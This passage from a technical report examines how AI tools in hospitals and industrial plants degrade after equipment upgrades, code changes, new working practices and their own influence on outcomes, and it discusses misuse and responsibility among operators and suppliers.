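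The maker then calculated a threshold from local data, which lowered the recall rate but exposed a second problem. The rate jumped at four of the machines partway through the period, on different dates. Records stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, although nobody had altered the AI tool. The tool's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one.

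The software upgrade changed how the machines turned X-rays into images, and the tool's scores rose with no matching rise in cancer. The scores rose at each machine on its own upgrade date, which is strong evidence that the upgrade was the cause, because a change in the women who came for screening would not have followed those dates. The new images evidently did not look more suspicious to people, since the human first reader's monthly recall rate stayed low, at 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrades and 2.5% to 7.9% after them.

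Converting the new images back to the old style would have required details of the image processing that a hospital doesn't normally have. The maker instead set separate thresholds, 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. With these, the tool would have recalled 13.0% of women in the test data and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found, while the first reader recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%. Moving a threshold works when an upgrade pushes most scores in the same direction and roughly preserves their order, but it can't restore detail that the new processing removes. A tool that inspects parts on a production line is vulnerable in the same way if a firmware update changes its camera's contrast or sharpening.

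The closest recent parallel is a test of Google's mammography system, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). In records of 115,973 women from 2015 and 2016, the system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older model of machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model by the same manufacturer. This gap is weaker evidence than the jumps in Grampian because the two machines imaged different women. The newer machine also supplied only 4,692 cases, compared with 77,840 from the older one.

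Kelly and colleagues also tried the system in 2023 at 12 London screening sites in *shadow running*, where it processed live cases without affecting anyone's care. They had set the threshold from the 2016 data. After about two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team made the threshold stricter, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. It ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as it had in the old records. The two sets of images were taken seven years apart, and the human readers' results had also shifted, so nobody can attribute the difference to the equipment alone.

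Radiologists can be happy with the images from a new machine while an AI tool's results get worse, so their own experience is a poor guide to how the machine will affect the tool. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), by William Lotter's team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, used 28,278 mammograms from 2010 to 2019 to compare radiologists with 11 AI models from a public competition, and with an ensemble of such models, across seven settings that included the machine version. For each standard deviation increase in X-ray exposure, the share of healthy women whom the ensemble correctly cleared fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the radiologists' performance did not change significantly. Stronger breast compression had a small effect on the radiologists and no significant effect on the AI.

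A varied training set should help, but it often contains few examples of some equipment or software versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, a 2026 case study of a mammography collection, lists the software used for each examination. One configuration of an older machine accounts for 45.8% of the collection, while versions 1.7 and 1.8 of the newer machine's software account for 1.8% and 2.5%. A developer could truthfully say that a tool trained on this collection covers both versions, though it would have about 18 times as many examples from the older configuration as from version 1.8.

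### When a hospital's data channels got new codes

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the record system in its intensive care units. The old system stored heart rate under the code 211, and the new one used 220045. Every other clinical measurement got a new code too. A model that read heart rate from code 211 now got no data, even though the clinical meaning of a given heart rate had not changed.

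In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues measured the effect using records of 21,877 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012. Public versions of these records hide the true dates, so the team obtained special permission to use the year of each stay. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

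The team retrained each model every year on all earlier years and tested it on the next. The AUROC of a random forest that used the raw codes still fell by up to 0.29 from its first test year, and the other three kinds of model lost between 0.13 and 0.22. Retraining couldn't help when the switch happened because none of the earlier records used the new codes. Most of the models did not recover quickly afterwards, probably because records under the old codes still dominated the training data. Only one, a neural network designed to handle missing values, began to recover, after about two years.

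The team fixed this with a translation table that grouped the 181 codes into 68 clinical quantities, so that 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate, and converted the units to match. This is the conversion $g(h^{-1}(X))$ in practice. The largest loss fell from 0.29 to 0.06 for the random forest and from 0.13 to 0.01 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The grouping also raised the average scores, so it did not make the models worse in ordinary years. The remaining losses may reflect real changes in patients and care, which relabelling cannot correct.

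Experts had to build the table by hand, and it fits only this hospital's database. Automatically grouping the codes by their written descriptions helped two of the four kinds of model somewhat, but not the other two. Compressing the raw data into fewer variables with a standard statistical method gave worse results than using the data unchanged.

The usual way of testing, with the years shuffled together, would have hidden most of this. Tested that way, as in the cross-validation of the gas-sensor models, the random forest on raw codes scored 0.82, but it averaged only 0.76 over successive future years. With the grouped quantities, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85, so the shuffled test was misleading mainly for the most fragile model. These are old records and 2019 methods, but any model that identifies a channel only by its code still has the same weakness. Renaming tags during a control-system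 upgrade can quickly recreate the problem unless someone records which new tag corresponds to which old one.

### Copying a model to a sister plant

Companies that own several similar plants have a reason to build a model once and reuse it. In *Ethics and AI*, McDermid, a software engineer at the University of York and a non-executive director of HSE, asks how anyone would know that an algorithm that worked at one site won't create new hazards at another with a different configuration. He gives no data. Zou and colleagues come to a similar view from the supplier's side. In their experience, suppliers have to agree the data channels and permitted ranges with each customer, because plants differ physically and customers want different results.

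Two plants built from the same drawings still differ in the condition of their equipment, their feedstock and the calibration of their instruments. Few measurements show how much this matters, but some of the cases above give an idea. The Grampian threshold was in effect a copied setting, and it recalled more than nine times as many women as the service did. At the BASF reactor, Bogojeski and colleagues saw one network's error triple when the plant loaded a new charge of catalyst, even though the reactor and instruments were the same. A sister plant would normally differ by more than that. A copied model may still save work as a starting point for a local one. The risk is in also copying the original test results, which describe the first plant.

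The best-known failure of this kind, which involved no AI, was the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, on 4 June 1996. It veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its flight. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion, from the smaller Ariane 4. Part of that software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the value could not grow that large on an Ariane 4 trajectory. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and the number overflowed. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. Ariane 5 didn't need this calculation after lift-off. The software did what its designers intended, but on a rocket outside its design scope. Unlike this software, a statistical model used outside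 its scope seldom raises an error.

### A controller that stayed in use after a shutdown

In one case, by contrast, the automation company Yokogawa and the synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials say their AI controller remained usable after a chemical plant in Japan shut down for maintenance. The controller, which has run a distillation column at the plant, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward which actions work.

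A controller may keep working after a maintenance shutdown because maintenance is mostly cleaning, inspection and like-for-like replacement, which tend to return equipment to the condition the controller was designed for. It also gets continual feedback. If the column responds a little differently after the shutdown, the measured levels and temperatures drift from their targets and the controller can correct for it, whereas a soft sensor can't be corrected until the next laboratory sample. This protection depends on accurate instruments, because a controller responds to a wrong reading as if it were right.

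The claim comes from the supplier and its customer, and it has not had the outside scrutiny that the mammography tools received. It covers only the same column at the same plant, not different column internals, repositioned thermometers or a copy of the controller at another site.

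## How do new working practices, including those the tool causes, undermine it?

A plant can take a tool outside its design scope without changing any equipment. The training records depend on the equipment, but also on what the plant bought, how staff ran the plant, which defects they let through and how they wrote things down.

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of models that each track one piece of equipment, lists material variability, changed process settings and new operating regimes as causes of concept drift. As with the feed at the Slovnaft depropanizer, a new product grade causes drift only if the model has no input for it. The review adds that drift can recur, which makes it easy to miss. If a soft sensor's average error is 1 unit on the usual grade and 5 on a grade the plant makes one week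 in four, the monthly average is 2, which may look acceptable. Changed settings can do as much harm as new parts. In Jourdan's milling tests, a 10% faster feed left the models barely better than guessing.

An AI inspection tool can start giving wrong results when a plant changes which defects it accepts. Operations Engineer, a trade magazine, describes a pilot in which British nuclear regulators and companies discussed an AI tool for interpreting structural inspections. The participants said that changes in organisational culture and in attitudes to defects could make its output invalid, though they did not measure these effects. Suppose a camera tool learned from inspectors who accepted scratches up to 0.5 mm long, and the plant then lowers the limit to 0.3 mm. A part with a 0.4 mm scratch produces the same image as before, so the tool still passes it. The tool must be retrained on verdicts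 that follow the new limit. If it estimated scratch length instead, the plant would only have to change the limit.

*Record-keeping.* *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospitals a checklist of such changes, and its supplement collects measured cases. When American hospitals moved to a new edition of the international list of diagnosis codes, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20% in insurance claims from over 18 million adults. After new billing codes were introduced for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recorded severe cases rose 2.8-fold almost overnight. Recorded mortality among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had started to apply the label to milder illness. Unlike the new codes at Beth Israel, which affected a model's inputs,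 the sepsis codes affected the outcome that a model would learn to predict. Similarly, if a factory tied a bonus to the number of breakdowns, supervisors might log more stoppages as planned.

*Staff who respond differently.* The supplement also cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. A test in the middle of the night suggests that somebody is worried. If the hospital makes that test routine, the order no longer indicates worry, and patients' risk scores can rise for no medical reason. Likewise, an extra laboratory sample at a refinery may indicate that an experienced operator suspects a problem, and that sign is lost when a new operator samples strictly by timetable.

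### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

The University of Michigan's hospital used a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours, and the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts. According to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle.

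Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, attribute the problem to concept drift, a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now come from the virus. But the hospital had also cancelled elective surgery, which changed the mix of patients it admitted, and that alone would shift the tool's inputs.

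In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. From the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case to the third week after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Emptier wards explain some of this. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would amount to 14% of those who remained. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from either sicker patients or more false alarms. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they can't tell which from the counts. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to alerts around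 bacterial sepsis.

Later evaluations suggest that the pandemic was only part of the problem. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the original model over 922,754 cases, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original silently alongside its 2022 successor on patients seen between 2023 and 2025, long after the first wave. The original scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the four health systems.

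The successor, which each site had tuned on its own records, did better everywhere, with 0.82 at Michigan and up to 0.92 elsewhere. It still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of flagged patients at Michigan had sepsis, and 20% to 26% at the other three sites. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one copied from either site to the other would have been badly wrong. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

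The original model's inputs included antibiotics, which the 2026 validation lists as a possible reason for the model's poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score partly repeated the staff's own judgement and would change if their prescribing habits changed.

### A warning that prevents the failure it predicts

The tool also affects what staff do. Suppose a maintenance tool flags 100 machines, 60 of which would fail within a month without repair. Crews repair 90 of the 100, chosen at random, and every repair works. About 6 of the remaining 10 machines fail. The tool was right about 60 machines and the crews prevented about 54 breakdowns, but the log shows only about 6 failures from 100 warnings.

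A model retrained on that log learns that machines with the warning signs have a 6% risk of failure. If machines without the signs fail 8% of the time, the model will rank the flagged machines as safer. Even without retraining, a manager who reads the log may decide that 94% of the warnings were false and tell the crews to ignore them.

In general, if a share $p$ of flagged machines would fail untreated, crews repair a share $r$ of them at random and a repair prevents failure with probability $e$, the log shows a failure rate of

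$$p\,(1 - r e)$$

which here is $0.6 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.06$. The better the crews respond, the less dangerous the warning signs look. With $A$ for what the crew does,

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_a P(Y \mid X, a)\,P(a \mid X)$$

and the tool has changed only $P(a \mid X)$, how often crews repair machines with given readings. The machines themselves fail exactly as they did before. The log therefore shows concept drift, but the usual cure of refitting on recent data teaches the model the wrong lesson.

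The size and even the direction of the error depend on what the plant counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Result for the 100 warnings |
|---|---|
| Breakdowns only | 6% |
| Breakdowns and every repair | 96% |
| Breakdowns among unrepaired machines only | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Truth, had nobody repaired anything | 60% |

*Filtering Misleading Repair Log Labels to Improve Predictive Maintenance Models* explains that many companies have no record of actual faults and use lists of replaced parts instead, although the replaced parts were often not faulty. When a tool is trained on such a list, every repair it prompts counts as a correct prediction, even if the repair wasn't needed.

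Counting only the unrepaired machines gives the right answer here because the crews chose which machines to repair at random. Real crews repair the worst machines first, so the ones they leave are healthier than average. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) describes this selection as the main obstacle to learning from past maintenance data.

Fixed replacement schedules also distort the log. When a plant replaces all its machines on one date, the log can't show how long the working ones would have lasted. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) shows that an analyst who uses only the lifetimes that ended in failure will underestimate how long machines last and replace them too often. The paper corrects this with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which divides the failures at each age by the number of machines still under observation at that age, so a machine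 replaced at 300 days counts as a survivor up to day 300. This works because the replacement date does not depend on a machine's condition. A predictive tool breaks that assumption by sending crews to the machines most likely to fail next, and the same estimator would then overestimate how long machines last.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it judges likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. Maintenance warnings have the opposite effect, because the repairs they prompt prevent the predicted failure.

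Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. If predictions are performative, the data depend on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results once people act on that model, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the model's error on a case $Z$. The *performative risk* is then

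$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

or, in words, the model's average error in the conditions that its own use creates. A test on old records measures something else, the error in conditions that the previous way of working created.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining on the latest data converges to a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge.

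Both outcomes are possible with the 100 machines. Suppose crews repair 90 of them when the model estimates that machines with the warning signs have more than a 20% risk of failure, and none otherwise. The first model estimates 60%, so crews repair 90 and 6 machines fail. The next model estimates 6%, so crews repair none and 60 fail. The model after that estimates 60% again. The plant alternates between 6 and 60 failures a month for as long as it retrains the model only on the latest month's data.

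Suppose instead that crews repair a share of the flagged machines equal to the predicted risk. The predictions go 60%, 24%, 46%, 33% and settle at 37.5%. Crews then repair 37.5% of the flagged machines, and 60% of the rest fail, which is 37.5% of the total. The model is now perfectly calibrated, and further retraining would not change it. But 37 or 38 machines break down each month, compared with 24 under the first model, whose prediction of 60% looked far too pessimistic. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) also distinguishes between wanting an accurate prediction and wanting a particular outcome. A maintenance department wants fewer breakdowns, so a close match between predictions and the log is the wrong target for its model.

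### Retraining in simulated hospitals

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this process in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using the records of about 130,000 intensive-care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. *Annals of Internal Medicine* later published a version of the work. The patients and their measurements were real, but the models' influence on care was simulated. The team assumed that staff would act on some correct warnings and prevent those deaths, so it changed those patients' records from "died" to "survived".

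For the retraining test, they divided the Boston records into ten successive periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period, simulated its use in the next, altered the records to reflect its effects, retrained the model and repeated the process. After each retraining they set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so any decline in the model would appear mainly as lower specificity, the share of survivors it correctly clears.

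When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining reduced the model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and its specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so it would raise 73 false alarms for every 100 survivors instead of 56. The losses levelled off after two or three rounds. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no influence on care, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death and 0.41 when 50% did. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as a model trained on the maintenance log would.

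A tenfold increase in prevented deaths added less to the loss than the first 5% had caused, which suggests that prevented deaths are not the whole explanation. Another likely contributor is Vaid and colleagues' assumption that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged to be safe came to harm because staff paid them less attention. This adds deaths among patients with low scores, and a model that must catch 90% of deaths can catch those only by lowering its threshold for everyone. However, they say that retraining impaired the models even with little or no such neglect.

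Using one model can also damage the data used to train another. In a second test, the team simulated the use of a tool that predicts acute kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training records, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When the team assumed that half of the kidney tool's correct warnings were effective, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, so a hospital that checked only AUROC might have seen little wrong.

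In a third test, both tools ran at once. When staff treated a patient in response to one tool's prediction, the patient's condition changed and the other tool's existing prediction went out of date. This happened to 259 predictions when staff acted on a tenth of correct warnings, and to 12,803 when they acted on three quarters. Vaid and colleagues recommend making all predictions again after every change in treatment, which requires new measurements each time.

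Nobody knows how often staff act on such warnings or how often acting helps, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not forecast any hospital's losses. The only relevant evidence from the sepsis evaluation suggests that the effect is weak. After the new model went live, the rate of sepsis at all four health systems stayed in line with earlier years, but it should have fallen if the alerts had prevented many cases.

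In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid claims that the findings apply equally outside health care. The mechanism surely does, as the maintenance example shows. Direct industrial evidence is harder to find. Research from 2025 and 2026 describes how maintenance distorts failure records and how to correct for it, but apparently not how much a deployed predictive tool has changed the records of its own plant.

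### Recovering the risk without repair

All the remedies are ways to work out what would have happened if nobody had acted, and each has drawbacks. The easiest is to record every warning, whether anyone acted on it, what they did and what they found. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved. Its team compared operators' logs, fault codes from the control system and maintenance records, accepted a fault only if two of the three agreed, and sent unclear cases to experts. They also kept planned maintenance separate from failures.

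Recording the repairs that staff make is not enough to correct the model. Vaid and colleagues, working with hospital models, tried adding an input for whether staff had acted on an earlier warning, but the models came to rely on it too heavily. They also tried removing the data of patients whom staff had treated in response to a warning, which leaves fewer examples of an already rare outcome. Neither method fully restored specificity. They add that a hospital without such records may have to discard the data of every patient who ever had a positive prediction, and that it would have to stop using its models until proper tracking was in place.

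With good records, engineers can model the outcome without repair, $P(Y \mid X, \text{no repair})$, instead of the outcome in the log. Suppose that of 100 flagged machines, 50 run hot and would fail 90% of the time without repair, while 50 run cooler and would fail 30% of the time. Crews repair 48 of the hot machines and 42 of the cooler ones. About 4.2 of the 10 unrepaired machines fail, which suggests a risk of 42%, but the true risk without repair across all 100 is 60%. Estimating the risk separately for hot and cooler machines and weighting each group by its share of the original 100 gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$.

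This correction works only if the log records whatever guided the crews' choice of machines. If they chose by the sound of the bearings and nobody wrote that down, no calculation will remove the bias. The correction also needs some unrepaired machines of each kind. Here the 90% would be based on only two hot machines, and if the crews had repaired all 50, the log would contain nothing about what happens to hot machines left unrepaired. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) suggests modelling the wear itself and treating each repair as an event that changes a machine's state of wear. This uses every machine's history, including those that never fail, but engineers have to know or estimate how each kind of repair affects wear.

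A comparison group avoids these assumptions. The plant leaves a random selection of flagged machines unrepaired and counts how many fail. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), which uses synthetic data for machine tools, assumes that each failure costs $25,000. If 6 of 10 unrepaired machines failed, the breakdowns would cost about $150,000, less the cost of the 10 repairs not made, and the result would be compatible with any true risk from about 26% to 88%. If 30 of 50 failed, the range would narrow to about 45% to 74%, but the breakdowns would cost about $750,000, less the cost of 50 repairs.

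Withholding repairs to collect failure data may be worth the money for a conveyor motor with a spare beside it. On a hazardous plant, the failure could be a leak of flammable or toxic material, and the people who might be hurt have not agreed to take part in an experiment. The case for withholding repairs gets weaker as the tool gets better, because the site has more reason to think that the machines it knowingly leaves in service will fail. A British nuclear site has to show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, and it could hardly do so while leaving a known fault in place to improve a data set.

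Such a plant has to get its evidence in other ways. One option is to withhold repairs only where a failure would be harmless, though the results may not apply to more critical equipment. The plant can also inspect the parts that crews remove. The warning was probably right if a bearing is cracked and probably false if it is unworn. If technicians inspected all 90 repaired machines and found serious damage in 54, the plant could reasonably estimate that 60% of the warnings were right, without waiting for more failures. The inspections take skilled technicians' time, and somebody has to judge whether a half-worn part would have lasted the month.

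## What kinds of misuse follow, and who is responsible for them?

After a plant changes around an AI tool, some people don't notice and keep using the tool as before, some notice and do the same, some give it new work, and some stop paying attention to it. Researchers and lawmakers had terms for such behaviour long before AI tools became common in plants, but they don't all mean the same thing by "misuse".

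### Published classifications

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people treat automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who work with the automation. Abuse can encourage both misuse and disuse, so an operator's mistake may result from a designer's or manager's decision.

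Misuse in this sense means relying on the tool too much, while misapplication means using it when it no longer fits the plant. If an operator at the depropanizer follows the purity estimate after a change of feed, and no laboratory result has yet contradicted it, the operator is misapplying the tool but has no evidence for rejecting the estimate. An operator who still follows it after three contradictory samples is also over-relying on it.

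Safety standards define misuse by what the designer intended. ISO 12100, the international standard on machinery safety, defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has a similar definition. It covers use that departs from a system's intended purpose, if the provider could reasonably have predicted the human behaviour behind it, or the way the system would interact with others, whether or not those use AI. Continuing to use a tool as usual while equipment ages is surely foreseeable human behaviour.

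The process-safety literature doesn't seem to have its own agreed list of types of misuse. The closest is in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of the Norwegian energy company Equinor. It covers the risks when AI becomes part of a plant's safety barriers, the equipment and tasks that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. The technical factors include model drift and training data with many records of normal operation but few of abnormal events. The interaction factors are over-reliance on the AI, outright rejection of it and loss of human oversight. The organisational factors include unclear roles, operators losing their skills, and a failure to set aside resources for maintaining the model. These are risk factors rather than types of misuse, but the list is useful because it includes unfunded model maintenance as well as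 operators' over-reliance on the AI.

### What people do after the plant has changed

None of these classifications separates people by what they know about a change. This matters when choosing a guard, because telling staff about a change helps those who were unaware of it but does little about those who already knew. The table sorts cases by what the user knows and does. The last row covers cases where nobody is using the tool. These are not misapplication, but changes to a plant can cause them too.

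| What the user knows and does | Industrial example | Visible sign | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is unaware of the change and carries on | Operators follow a column's purity estimate after the refinery switches to a heavier feed | Several laboratory results in a row fall on the same side of the estimate | Regular reference measurements, and a rule that whoever changes the plant tells the tool's owner |
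| Knows of the change and carries on | A workshop fits a three-edged cutter and keeps a wear model trained on two-edged ones | The tool's last test is older than the latest work on the equipment | A list, agreed in advance, of changes that suspend the tool until somebody retests it |
| Applies the tool to a new unit or purpose | A company copies a soft sensor to a sister plant, or uses its errors to diagnose faults | Equipment, readings or users that are missing from the statement of design scope | A new test on that unit or task, with shadow running before anyone acts on the output |
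| Gives an advisory tool control | An engineer connects a recommended temperature directly to the controller, or operators accept every recommendation unread | The tool can write to the control system, or nobody has rejected a recommendation for months | A hazard review, limits on what the tool can change, and a shutdown function that works without it |
| Ignores a tool that still works | Crews stop inspecting the machines that a maintenance tool flags | Staff close warnings without an inspection | A threshold that suits the current failure rate, and a record of what each inspection found |

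Operators may keep relying on a tool because they don't know that it has stopped working properly. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The cause was a fault in the system, not a change in what it was measuring, but the crew kept relying on something that had worked before, much like operators after an unannounced change of feed.

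People sometimes keep using a tool after a change they know about, and they often don't know what effect the change will have. Even Jourdan, who ran the milling tests, wrongly expected the new spindle motor to matter little. A workshop that fitted the same motor and kept its wear model would have made the same mistake as a specialist.

People also have a financial reason to keep the tool running. Suppose a soft sensor saves a plant €2,000 a day, and a retest would mean two weeks on the fallback, the method of operation without the tool. Somebody would have to justify a certain loss of €28,000 now, while the loss from a wrong estimate is uncertain, comes later and may fall on another department or a customer. It therefore helps to agree the list of changes that suspend the tool's use before anyone is under pressure to keep it running.

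A tool can fail when it is moved to a new unit or used for a new purpose, even if the plant hasn't changed. McDermid gives the example of a self-driving goods vehicle that a company brings onto a chemical site. Its makers trained it to recognise pedestrians using images that probably didn't include people in high-visibility clothing, so it may not detect people wearing such clothing, even though humans see it easily.

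Chatbots make it much easier to try a tool on a new task, because nobody has to build anything. Some plants already use AI to troubleshoot their processes. *Is AI Actually Ready for Process Troubleshooting?*, a column in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, recommends checking every conclusion against a mass and energy balance and asking whether the diagnosis accounts for everything staff can see. Staff should also check whether they can see everything the diagnosis implies. For example, if a steam-heated exchanger has a low outlet temperature reading and a chatbot's diagnosis is fouled tubes, steam consumption should have fallen too.

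*Giving an advisory tool control.* *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (IChemE, 2024) summarises a roundtable that the Institution of Chemical Engineers held in October 2024. Participants thought AI had executive control of a plant much less often than it monitored or designed one, but they saw a clear drive towards giving it control.

A tool's good record as an adviser can be misleading evidence that it is ready to run the process by itself. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in a year, 20 of which would upset the process, and operators reject 18 of those 20. The plant's records show only two upsets, but without the operators the tool would have caused 20. A change to the plant can make the problem worse by increasing the number of bad recommendations after the company has removed the people who used to reject them.

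Operators may also be unable to take back control in time. PERA's *Process Plant Optimization Using AI*, an undated practitioner's note, describes a high-pressure polyethylene reactor under model-based control. If that control failed, the operator could not correct the pressure fast enough to prevent a release, and such releases have been known to break windows a mile away. A kill switch would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone in it. The solution was a set of fast automatic sequences that returned the reactor to a safe state. A rule that the operator can always override the tool offers little protection on such a plant.

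Markussen and colleagues explain why companies may find it easier to put AI in a control function than in a safety function. Norwegian offshore rules require the two functions to be separate, so the requirements for control software are not particularly strict. This is safe only if something independent of the AI can detect danger, such as a shutdown system with its own pressure sensor and a fixed limit.

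*Ignoring a tool that still works.* Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to thresholds that somebody set without considering how rare the condition is. If a share $p$ of machines is about to fail, and the tool flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the healthy ones, the chance that a flagged machine really is about to fail is

$$\frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose a tool flags 90% of failing machines and 2% of healthy ones. When 1 machine in 100 is about to fail, 31% of its warnings are right. Then the plant buys better bearings, and only 1 machine in 1,000 is about to fail. The tool still separates failing from healthy machines as well as before, but now only 4% of its warnings are right. Crews make about 22 wasted inspections for each useful one, so they would probably stop acting on the warnings, and the plant would lose the use of the tool because it improved its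 equipment. A stricter threshold might keep the warnings useful, but the tool would miss more failures.

Staff sometimes reject a tool for other reasons, and Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who refused automated controllers and so lost the benefits.

### When users never learned the limits

In everyday speech, "misuse" implies that the user did something wrong. The word fits an engineer who reads that a soft sensor is invalid during shutdowns and uses it during one anyway, but it fits poorly for an operator who never heard about a change of feed, or who heard about it but didn't know that the formula has no input for feed composition. Lee and See treat misuse as inadvertent, so they don't mean the word as an accusation, but most people will still hear it as one.

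Under the AI Act, whether a use counts as misuse depends largely on what the provider wrote. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If those documents offer purity estimates for distillation columns and never mention the feed, a refinery that changes its feed and gets wrong estimates is arguably still using the tool for its intended purpose, and so has not misused it in the legal sense. Broad claims in a sales brochure can widen the intended purpose further.

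A supplier can also make the limits too strict, for example by stating in the instructions that the tool is valid only while the process stays as it was during training. Every plant would eventually break that condition, and no operator could tell from the control room when it had happened. A limit that users can't check does little except shift the blame to them. A limit is more useful if it is based on something they can observe, such as the source of the feed, the model of an instrument or the largest acceptable gap between an estimate and a laboratory result.

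### Operator, supplier or organisation?

Operators are closest to the process and usually have the authority to override the tool. Markussen and colleagues argue that understanding the process deeply will in most cases help people detect an unsafe condition more than understanding how the AI works, and experienced operators have that knowledge of the process. If an operator had time to think and still followed the screen when the laboratory results and the steam meter both contradicted it, some blame is reasonable.

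But Markussen and colleagues also provide much of the operators' defence. They cite research showing that as a system becomes more capable and complex, users become less able to understand it and monitor it reliably. Bad data can also mislead both the software and the operator. PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants* describes a urea reactor in the 1990s whose operators often did not understand the actions of a rule-based expert system. An operator who can't explain a tool's normal actions will struggle to recognise an abnormal one. Ringstad and colleagues object more generally that proposals for managing AI risk rely too heavily on the user as the last barrier and assume that meaningful oversight is possible.

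The argument for holding suppliers responsible is that they know what the training data contained, which a customer can't work out from the tool's output. They also know that plants age, replace parts and buy different materials. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as requiring providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, and changes to a plant are easy to anticipate.

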